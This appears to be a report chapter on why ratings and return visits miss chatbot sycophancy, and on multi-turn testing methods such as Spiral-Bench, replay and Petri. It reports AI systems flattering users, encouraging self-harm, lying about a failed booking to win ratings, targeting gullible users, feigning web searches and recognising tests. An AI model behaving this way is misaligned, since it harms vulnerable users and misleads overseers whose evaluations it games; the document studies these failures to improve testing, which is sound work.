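*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds detail about how OpenAI made the decision. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke on condition of anonymity.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because they didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, according to reporters, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

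The account of the A/B test comes from unnamed employees. Four of them said one candidate, later called HH, did best because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

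OpenAI's account supports the outline of this story, though it mentions only "usage patterns", not daily returns. OpenAI describes the warning as a vague feeling among some testers, while the employees say a team had identified the problem by name. If the employees are right, the decision to launch is harder to defend. The accounts also emphasize different causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, whereas OpenAI blamed a combination of changes.

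After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored a late-March version known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the report, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, confirmed that these emails first drew the company's attention to the new behaviour.

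Users exposed HH's blatant flattery within three days, but a milder form had been in use for a month and stayed in use after the rollback. Ratings and return visits are much worse at revealing this milder kind of problem.

### Ratings come before the consequences

A person who presses thumbs-up is usually judging an answer they have just read. In the invented conversation about the distant sister, the user may be delighted with the letter breaking off contact because it is well written and expresses exactly how they feel. The sister's reaction, and any regret, will come after the rating.

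Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people react to advice of this kind. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants read a dilemma and imagined being the person in it whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 participants each had an eight-turn conversation with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives.

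Participants who received support in the live chat rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who received criticism, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the written dilemmas, where participants who received support rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to make repairs. In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

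Yet people rated the supportive answers 9–15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chat, participants who had received supportive answers were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. A provider that chose between the two versions by ratings or intended returns would have picked the one that left people less willing to reconcile.

The experiments had no neutral version for comparison, which makes these percentages hard to apply to an ordinary update. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one version of the live chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap in ratings may reflect dislike of the second version's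 harshness as much as approval of the first version's support. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. A provider comparing a flattering chatbot with a balanced one might find a smaller gap in ratings.

Another limitation of the live chat is that nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The written dilemmas partly avoid this problem because a crowd had already judged who was at fault, but participants only imagined being involved.

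The chatbot's support changed how right participants felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, while a friendly tone made no significant difference to either. A reviewer who checks only whether a new personality sounds too gushing could therefore miss a calm, professional chatbot that always takes the user's side. Participants could miss it too, and often described the supportive model as "objective" or "fair".

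### The affected user may welcome the harmful answer

Cheng and colleagues assigned people to a flattering or critical chatbot, so their results can't show how often such exchanges occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for a related problem, which they call disempowerment, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, moves the user's value judgements away from their own values, or leads the user to act against those values.

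A single transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of distortion. For example, confirming a user's delusional belief counted as severe potential for reality distortion. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers did not read users' conversations without permission and worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

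Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic, whose researchers led the study. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

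Belief distortion often resembled the invented conversation about the sister. The distorted beliefs were most commonly about what another person thinks or feels, and the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. In most of these cases, the user built on each confirmation and the distortion grew during the conversation. Distortions of value judgements and actions were more often stable, and the user kept returning for new verdicts or scripts.

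The researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it can't be explained simply by people rating more generously when they discuss their relationships.

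The pattern partly reversed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. If users seemed to have adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, or to have acted against their values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was below average. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then come back to complain that "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they still held it.

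This reversal is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers often identified the first two kinds of harm by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give lower ratings. The data can't show how many others acted on the advice and were satisfied, or regretted it but didn't return to say so. The study also didn't follow the same people over time to see whether an early thumbs-up was followed by a later thumbs-down.

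The higher ratings are also limited evidence. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who choose to leave feedback may not be typical. Someone who asks for a complete script for a difficult phone call may have good reason to be pleased with it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, which is not always harmful. The evidence shows that a provider can't count on affected users to object, but it doesn't show that every highly rated conversation of this kind did harm.

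### Few people rate, and an average hides rare harm

Even if every affected user objected, a provider might not see it in the average rating. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations and users rate 1% of them (an assumed figure), giving 1,000 ratings. Suppose also that severe failures occur in 1 in 1,300 conversations under the old version, a figure borrowed from the Claude study, and that an update doubles this rate.

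The old version produces about 77 severe failures and the new one about 154. With 1% of conversations rated, users rate fewer than one of the 77 extra failures on average. Even if every one of those ratings changes from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the share of positive ratings falls by only 0.77 out of 1,000, or less than 0.1 percentage point. Chance alone can easily move a score based on 1,000 ratings by more than that.

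More traffic doesn't solve the problem. With 100 million conversations, about 770 of the extra failures would receive a rating, but the overall score would still fall by less than 0.1 point. A provider with enough data could detect that change, but might reasonably think it too small to matter, especially if the update pleased many other users. If affected people were ten times as likely as others to rate their conversations, the score would still fall by less than one point. And if they tended to press thumbs-up, as in Anthropic's data, the doubling would raise the score slightly.

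Any measure averaged over all users can miss harm to a small share of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's 2025 analysis found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people. If all of them stopped using ChatGPT, the proportion of users who came back would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points.

An update can also change who leaves a rating. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over their observation period, particularly after May 2025. They couldn't identify the cause, but newer models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complained about those and personal conversations made up more of the remaining feedback. Random assignment in an A/B test makes the two groups of users comparable, but not necessarily the users in each group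 who choose to rate. A provider should therefore check whether the number of ratings and the topics of the rated conversations changed along with the score.

### Training on ratings can direct harm at a few users

A model trained on ratings may also learn to get good ratings in ways that the provider doesn't want. There is some evidence that OpenAI relied heavily on user preferences before the April update. An excerpt from the Wall Street Journal, which ziyunli reproduces in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes a method in which ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and OpenAI used their choices in training. According to unnamed people involved in the training, the method was known internally as "local user preference optimization". The excerpt also reports that some staff had warned against overusing these signals, and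 that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on them showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what can happen when training mainly rewards high user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated each answer. The researchers trained the model towards the answers that received a thumbs-up, collected new conversations and repeated the process. The conversations included therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

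The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs, violence or theft.

Some people who confide in a chatbot would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Those whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while those who seemed independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to identify them from the context and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

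A provider that looks only at ratings would count this as an improvement. The vulnerable 2% give more thumbs-up ratings and everyone else is as satisfied as before, so the average rises. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find only one with a vulnerable user.

General tests didn't reliably reveal the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about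 the error and began to talk users out of booking. A provider that relies on filters has to look for new behaviour that the filters miss.

The experiment shows that this kind of targeting is possible, but not that it happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI combines user feedback with other reward signals, some of which penalise bad answers. The experiment also used simulated users and conversations of only one or two turns. Most of the work used one small model, but the researchers found harmful behaviour in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. The gullible and independent users may have been easier to tell apart than they would be in real life, although the researchers report that the result didn't depend on telling the model outright that some users were gullible.

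A more carefully built reward signal also appears to avoid part of the problem. Companies often train a separate preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, then used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as unselected ones. This is better than one would expect from the raw thumbs-up data, but such a reward would not correct an existing fault.

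### A return visit can be a sign of value or of dependence

Some people return to a chatbot because it saved them an afternoon's work, and others because they have stopped making decisions without it. A daily return rate counts both kinds of visit the same. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the New York Times that the company pays attention to returns because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". That is probably true of most visits, but the people who depend on the chatbot most will also be among those who return most reliably.

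Sharma and colleagues found severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations with Claude. Some of these users consulted it compulsively, across as many as 300 exchanges, on questions such as whether to shower or eat first. Many worried about message limits or losing their conversations. Judged by engagement alone, these users would appear highly satisfied.

In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or distressed may have used the chatbot more. Either way, if the heaviest users are on average the worst off, a provider can't treat more use by itself as evidence that people are doing well.

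A safer version can also score worse on return visits. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in longer conversations. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack said that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

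This doesn't show that OpenAI gave up safety for growth. GPT-5 may have lost users because it was less pleasant or less useful in ordinary conversations, and a provider can try to restore warmth without restoring sycophancy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of some users' preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But a target for daily users doesn't measure which kind of warmth brought them back. A company that sets such a target also needs to measure sycophancy separately and be able to block a version that is too sycophantic, even if it meets the target.

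### A short A/B test ends too early

An A/B test records only what happens while it runs. The invented conversation about the distant sister lasted three weeks. A one-week test would have recorded kind replies and a satisfied user who came back every day. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the length of the April test, so outsiders can't tell what it could have caught.

Some harmful effects appear sooner. Cheng and colleagues changed people's views of a conflict in a single eight-turn conversation. A short test would include a harmful exchange like this but end before any damaged friendship or regret that followed. Extending the test would reveal those outcomes only if someone measured them.

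The version used for comparison also matters, because it may already have drifted. HH's main competitor was a version that Altman later described as too sycophantic. If each of five successive updates makes a chatbot slightly more agreeable, every test may show an acceptably small change even though the total over a year is large. To detect this, a provider has to compare new candidates with an older fixed version or a written standard, as well as with the current version.

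### What the metrics are good for, and how to improve them

User feedback is still useful because ratings quickly reveal obvious faults, including some that no tester has thought of. If an update breaks a feature or makes the chatbot refuse harmless requests, many people will press thumbs-down. Public complaints also exposed HH within a weekend, after it had passed OpenAI's own checks. Part of the lesson is that a large and varied group of users noticed a problem that a small test group had missed.

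By using satisfaction metrics, a provider also respects users' judgement. People generally know better than a provider whether an answer was useful to them, and adults are entitled to prefer a warm chatbot. Some of GPT-4o's admirers understood that they were talking to software and wanted to keep it anyway. A provider that dismissed every preference it disliked as dependence would be imposing its own idea of a good life. But these metrics measure whether users liked an answer, and a provider is wrong to treat them as a measure of whether the answer was good for those users.

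One remedy is to ask people, a week or a month after a conversation, whether they followed the advice and how it turned out. Claude users who regretted their actions gave low ratings, which is some evidence that people would report such regrets, but it is indirect because the study didn't question anyone again. Asking later would also miss people who have left, and it would probably fail to detect false beliefs, since the users who seemed to have adopted them remained satisfied.

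Longer holdout groups would help detect failures that take time to develop. A holdout group is a random set of users who keep the old version for weeks or months after everyone else has received the new one, so the provider can compare long-term outcomes between otherwise similar people. The study by OpenAI and MIT shows that a provider can follow nearly a thousand people for a month and ask about their well-being, but it doesn't show that a holdout group would have caught the problems of spring 2025. Holdouts also withhold improvements from some users, and they would have to end early if the old version proved unsafe. If the provider measured only return visits, a longer test could produce more evidence in favour of a version that makes users dependent.

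The case for splitting results by type of use is stronger. In the Claude study, the potential for harm was at least eight times as common in conversations about relationships as in those about software. An overall average could hide a change in personal advice that would be clear among personal conversations. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example are about relationships, and an update doubles the share with moderate or severe potential for harm from 8% to 16%. That adds 400 such conversations, which is 0.4% of all traffic but 8% of the relationship group.

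If users rate 1% of conversations, however, the relationship group would supply only 50 ratings, about four of them from the additional cases. Those four would probably be favourable, because the potentially harmful conversations in Anthropic's data received better ratings in every subject. Splitting the thumbs-up scores by subject would therefore show the provider a small and possibly more satisfied group of users. To find the harm, the provider has to split a different measure by subject, such as an assessment of whole conversations against written criteria.

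## How can long conversations be tested before release?

To find a failure that develops slowly before users do, a provider has to compare long conversations with the new version to long conversations with the old one. Few companies could pay enough people to do this for every update, so a language model usually simulates the user. The provider still has to decide what the simulated user talks about, and conversations that harmed real people are the best place to start.

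### What harmful conversations look like

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some came forward through a survey, and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

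After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot may do in a message, such as declaring love or claiming to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three messages before it as context. On 560 messages that the researchers coded by hand, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It was less reliable on some codes. For example, two researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages it flagged as violent thoughts. A provider could use such a model to choose messages for people to read, but shouldn't rely on its raw counts of rare events.

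More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Users and chatbots also encouraged each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer.

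The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which happened in 69 messages, the chatbots discouraged them or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, with 17% in the text and 33.3% in a chart.

Moore and colleagues selected these people because they had been harmed, and the study had no comparable logs from people who used the same chatbots without harm. Flattery might be just as common in those conversations. The study therefore can't show which patterns cause harm or how often harm occurs. Anthropic's study of ordinary Claude traffic is a better guide to frequency.

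The logs are more useful for deciding how long a test should be. They contain 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages and a mean of about 82, so the longer half must contain more than 90% of all the messages. Participants also had an average of about 250 conversations each, so a test that ends after one conversation leaves out most of their interaction with the chatbot.

### A multi-turn test, step by step

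A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Suppose the provider from the earlier example wants to test its "be warmer and more concise" edit over 40 turns before release.

The provider first chooses scenarios. The user with the distant sister is an obvious one, but other scenarios should cover subjects that the edit wasn't aimed at, because a harmful change might spread to them. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on relationship guidance, sycophancy on that subject fell to half the rate of Opus 4.6, and the improvement spread to other subjects. Some scenarios should also feature a user who is right, such as one whose sister really has been lying, because otherwise a chatbot that contradicts everybody would score well.

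The provider then writes instructions for the simulated user, covering the person's background, beliefs and way of writing. The instructions should make the user respond to what the chatbot writes. If the chatbot agrees that the sister is scheming, the user should become more certain, and if it suggests another explanation, the user should at least sometimes reconsider. If the user breaks off contact with her by turn 40 whatever the chatbot writes, the test can't show much difference between the versions.

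Next, the provider runs the old and new versions through the full product, with the same memory, filters, settings and (apart from the edit) system prompt that real users get. Each scenario needs several runs because the answers vary by chance. A different reply at turn 3 also leads to a different user message at turn 4, so the conversations diverge, and comparing turn 30 of one with turn 30 of another is not very informative. The provider therefore has to compare whole sets of conversations.

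A human or an AI judge scores each reply against written criteria without knowing which version produced it. The judge should also score each conversation as a whole, to catch failures that build up slowly. The provider then compares how the scores change from turn to turn under each version. Liu, Zheng and colleagues used blind scoring in a small pilot, reported in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*. They paired nine invented users with three chatbot set-ups for 12 turns each, then removed the system messages and other giveaways from the transcripts before two AI judges scored the 27 conversations.

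Results that Anthropic published in a post on users' well-being suggest that testing long conversations is worthwhile. On single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and the newer Opus 4.5 98.6%. In multi-turn scenarios, the older model responded appropriately in 56% of cases and the newer one in 86%. The two tests used different scenarios and criteria, but a provider that tested only single messages would have missed a large difference between the versions. Anthropic ran these tests without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the tests couldn't have caught a side effect of a prompt edit.

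### Spiral-Bench and an audit of ChatGPT

Spiral-Bench, which the researcher Sam Paech released in 2025, is an early public test of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it consists of 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. The open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may pursue conspiracy theories, develop a grand theory or show signs of mania. GPT-5 judges every reply. The tested model earns points for contradicting harmful statements, calming the user or recommending professional help, and loses them for flattery, dangerous advice or affirming delusions. On the resulting safety scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5 came first with 87, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, which told the user to lick a battery, came last with 22.4.

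GPT-5 ranked first in a test that it also judged, so the ranking needed a check by human graders. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provided a partial check. The team, mostly at Princeton University, included Paech and reused much of his method. They also tested ChatGPT through the website that ordinary users see, whereas Spiral-Bench and most other automated tests use the API.

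The researchers used each of 14 opening messages from Paech to start four conversations, one with ChatGPT-4o and one with ChatGPT-5 through both the website and the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2 played the user, with instructions to let itself be led into delusional thinking but not to start it. For the website conversations, research assistants copied every message back and forth by hand. Two assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushback, de-escalation, changing to a safer topic and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances.

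The human graders' average totals per turn were:

| Version tested | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

ChatGPT-5 did much better than ChatGPT-4o both through the API and on the website, which supports Spiral-Bench's overall result. But the API tests exaggerated the improvement. Harmful behaviour fell to less than a sixth of ChatGPT-4o's level in the API tests, but only to just under a third on the website. The API made ChatGPT-4o look worse than it was for users and ChatGPT-5 look slightly better, although the difference in ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviour is small enough to be due to chance.

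OpenAI had described the API models as the ones used in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't determine why they behaved differently from ChatGPT, but listed possible reasons, including the system prompt, safety filters and a router that can pass sensitive conversations to another model. Providers often change these parts of the product, so a test that bypasses them may miss the side effect it is meant to detect.

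The graders often disagreed. Across all eight behaviours, the correlation between the two assistants' scores for the same reply was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on referrals to help (0.68), which are easy to recognise, but poorly on sycophancy (0.21) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). This was partly because the categories overlapped, so one assistant might mark a passage as harmful advice and the other as reinforcing a delusion. GPT-5's scores correlated somewhat better with each assistant's scores, at about 0.5, than the assistants' scores did with each other. This could mean GPT-5 graded more consistently, but it doesn't prove its grades were correct.

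Averaging over many replies cancels out some of this disagreement, and the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used. A provider can therefore have some confidence in a large difference between versions, but much less in a small change in harmful advice. Fewer, clearer categories and more training for the graders would help.

### Two opposite results for one model name

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API conversations from early October 2025 with Paech's from mid-August. Both sets used the same 14 openings, and GPT-5 graded both. ChatGPT-4o had hardly changed. ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in August, but by October protective behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a roughly similar ratio.

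An unannounced model update is the most natural explanation, because the API name gpt-5-chat-latest refers to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. ChatGPT-4o's steady results also make a change in the simulated user or the judge a less likely cause. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5 after its launch to make it friendlier, though that wouldn't obviously make it safer.

OpenAI might instead have changed a filter or hidden instruction around the model, not its weights. Paech and the Princeton team also ran their tests separately, so their settings may have differed in a way that affected only ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4o is an imperfect control for this. It showed almost no protective behaviour through the API, and that might have stayed the same even if the simulated user had differed slightly. Chance could have contributed too, since an early difference can grow over 20 turns, but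 it is unlikely to explain such a large reversal on its own.

The size of the reversal also depends on the AI judge. The human graders recorded about 2.6 times as much protective as harmful behaviour in October, a much smaller imbalance than in the AI judge's grades, and the audit includes no human grades for August.

Large shifts in behaviour under a single model name are not unusual. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI edited system prompts and made other adjustments during that time, so the researchers couldn't separate the causes.

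A provider can avoid most of this uncertainty because, unlike an outside auditor, it can keep the old version. It should run both versions in the same week with the same simulated user and judge, and save the transcripts so that someone can grade them again later. If it instead compares a new result with a score from two months ago, any difference could have too many other causes.

### Why the average score isn't enough

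Averaging harm scores over a conversation can hide a slow failure. For example, if a judge scores the harm in each reply from 0 to 1, a 20-turn conversation that scores 0.5 throughout has the same average as one that worsens, scoring 0 for the first ten turns and 1 for the last ten.

Slope measures this difference. It is the average change in score per turn, taken from the straight line that best fits the scores. If s is the score at turn t, and s̄ and t̄ are the averages over the conversation, then:

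slope = Σ(t − t̄)(s − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

For the steady conversation, every s equals s̄, so the slope is 0. For the worsening conversation, the slope is 50/665, or about 0.075 per turn. Since the old version may get worse at the same rate, the provider has to compare the two versions' slopes.

A straight line describes a sudden change badly. In the worsening conversation, the fitted line starts below 0 and ends above 1, both impossible scores, and its slope makes the decline look gradual when the chatbot changed at turn 11. A better measure is time to first failure, the number of the first turn at which the score reaches a limit set by the provider. With a limit of 1, the worsening conversation fails at turn 11 and the steady one never fails. With a limit of 0.5, the steady conversation fails at turn 1, so the provider must choose the limit before seeing the results.

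Averaging the turn at which conversations fail can mislead, because it leaves out the conversations that never fail. Suppose the old version fails in two of ten conversations, both times at turn 5, and the new version fails in eight of ten, always at turn 15. Judged by this average, the new version seems to last three times as long, even though it fails four times as often. A fairer comparison uses the share of all conversations that have failed by turn 5, turn 10 and so on.

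An average score can hide how a chatbot's behavior changes during a conversation. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the website had nearly the same average score for referring the user to help, at 0.81 and 0.85. But ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased as the conversation continued and the user's delusion deepened. One assistant wrote that ChatGPT-4o had calmed the user and recommended professional help in the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7.

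The two models also reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree during the first few turns, and differed sharply only in the second half of the conversation. A five-turn test would have missed most of the improvement, and would presumably miss most of a regression that developed at the same pace.

Scores for individual turns can miss problems however the provider uses them. In one conversation, ChatGPT-5 persuaded the simulated user to call a crisis line. The user then claimed to be in an ambulance and later in hospital, apparently chatting the whole time, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively without questioning the story. A judge might approve of each reply, and only someone reading the whole conversation would notice that the story made no sense.

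### Replaying recorded conversations

A provider can also use OpenAI's replay method, in which the new version writes the next reply in a real conversation recorded with the old one. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. They used the replies to forecast how often each model would misbehave after release, for example by producing sexual content or deceiving the user about its tools. The researchers could compare the replays with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The advantage was smaller when rates had changed little. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the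 same.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product. This finding and the Princeton audit are both good reasons to run tests through the complete product.

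Replay has a more basic limitation for slow failures, because the user's later messages can't respond to the new version. If the provider replays the conversation about the sister at turn 40, the new version reads 39 replies from the old version, including its suggestions that there might be another explanation. Those suggestions have made the user calmer, so the new version may give a sensible answer. If the earlier replies had been its own, it might have been drafting the letter by then. Even replaying the conversation at every turn wouldn't show the new version's influence building up.

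In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated more than one turn, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. They were forecasting misbehaviour that a grader could identify in a single reply, so the result provides little evidence about harm that develops over many turns.

Anthropic used a related method to test whether a model can recover from a bad start. It had newer models continue conversations between users and older versions of Claude. In conversations about mental health struggles or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. In the sycophancy test, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the conversations and Haiku 4.5 in 37%, even though both had scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy in new conversations with a simulated user.

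Both results can be true because a model that rarely starts to flatter someone may still continue flattery it finds in the transcript. It treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The 10% is hard to interpret, though, because Anthropic didn't limit this test to conversations in which the older model had responded badly, so some may have needed no correction. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 because it trained Opus 4.5 to push back less. In testing, Haiku 4.5's pushback had sometimes felt excessive.

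The recovery test matters for updates because some users will be in the middle of a long conversation when a provider changes versions. A provider could also combine the methods by having a simulated user continue a real conversation. The opening would then be realistic, and the simulated user could respond to the new version's replies.

### Unrealistic users and models that recognise tests

Simulated users don't behave quite like people. Kimi K2 was instructed never to end the conversation, whereas a real person may get bored, go to bed or ask a friend. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate their simulated user against real conversations. Such a test can show that a failure is possible and whether one version is more prone to it, but not how often real users will encounter it.

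A model may also recognise that an artificial conversation is a test. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some behavioural evaluations. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests, which included coding and maths problems. It labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and about the same share of replayed ones. Replay is therefore much harder to recognise than standard tests, although the comparison didn't include long simulated conversations about personal problems.

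Test recognition causes the most trouble when it differs between versions. If both versions behave a little better because a conversation looks like a test, the provider may still see how they differ. But if the new model is better at recognizing tests, it may look safer without being safer for users. This is less of a concern for a prompt edit, since the model stays the same, but a new prompt could still change how often the model treats a conversation as a test.

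Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates tests that use simulated conversations. A person writes a short description of a scenario, an auditor model plays the user and invents the surroundings, and another model judges the transcript. To make the conversations more convincing, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a check that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before sending them, and its developers revised the scenarios by hand. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models stated in their reasoning that they suspected a test fell by a median of 47.3%. The effect on unstated suspicion is unknown.

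Making the test more realistic sometimes weakened it. The developers had made opportunities to misbehave less obvious and placed them later in the conversation, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such a change to the test doesn't mean the model has improved.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to give Petri's auditor more natural user messages in tests of sycophancy. The individual messages became more realistic, but the full conversations were still as easy to tell from real ones, probably because their subjects were harmful and they developed unnaturally.

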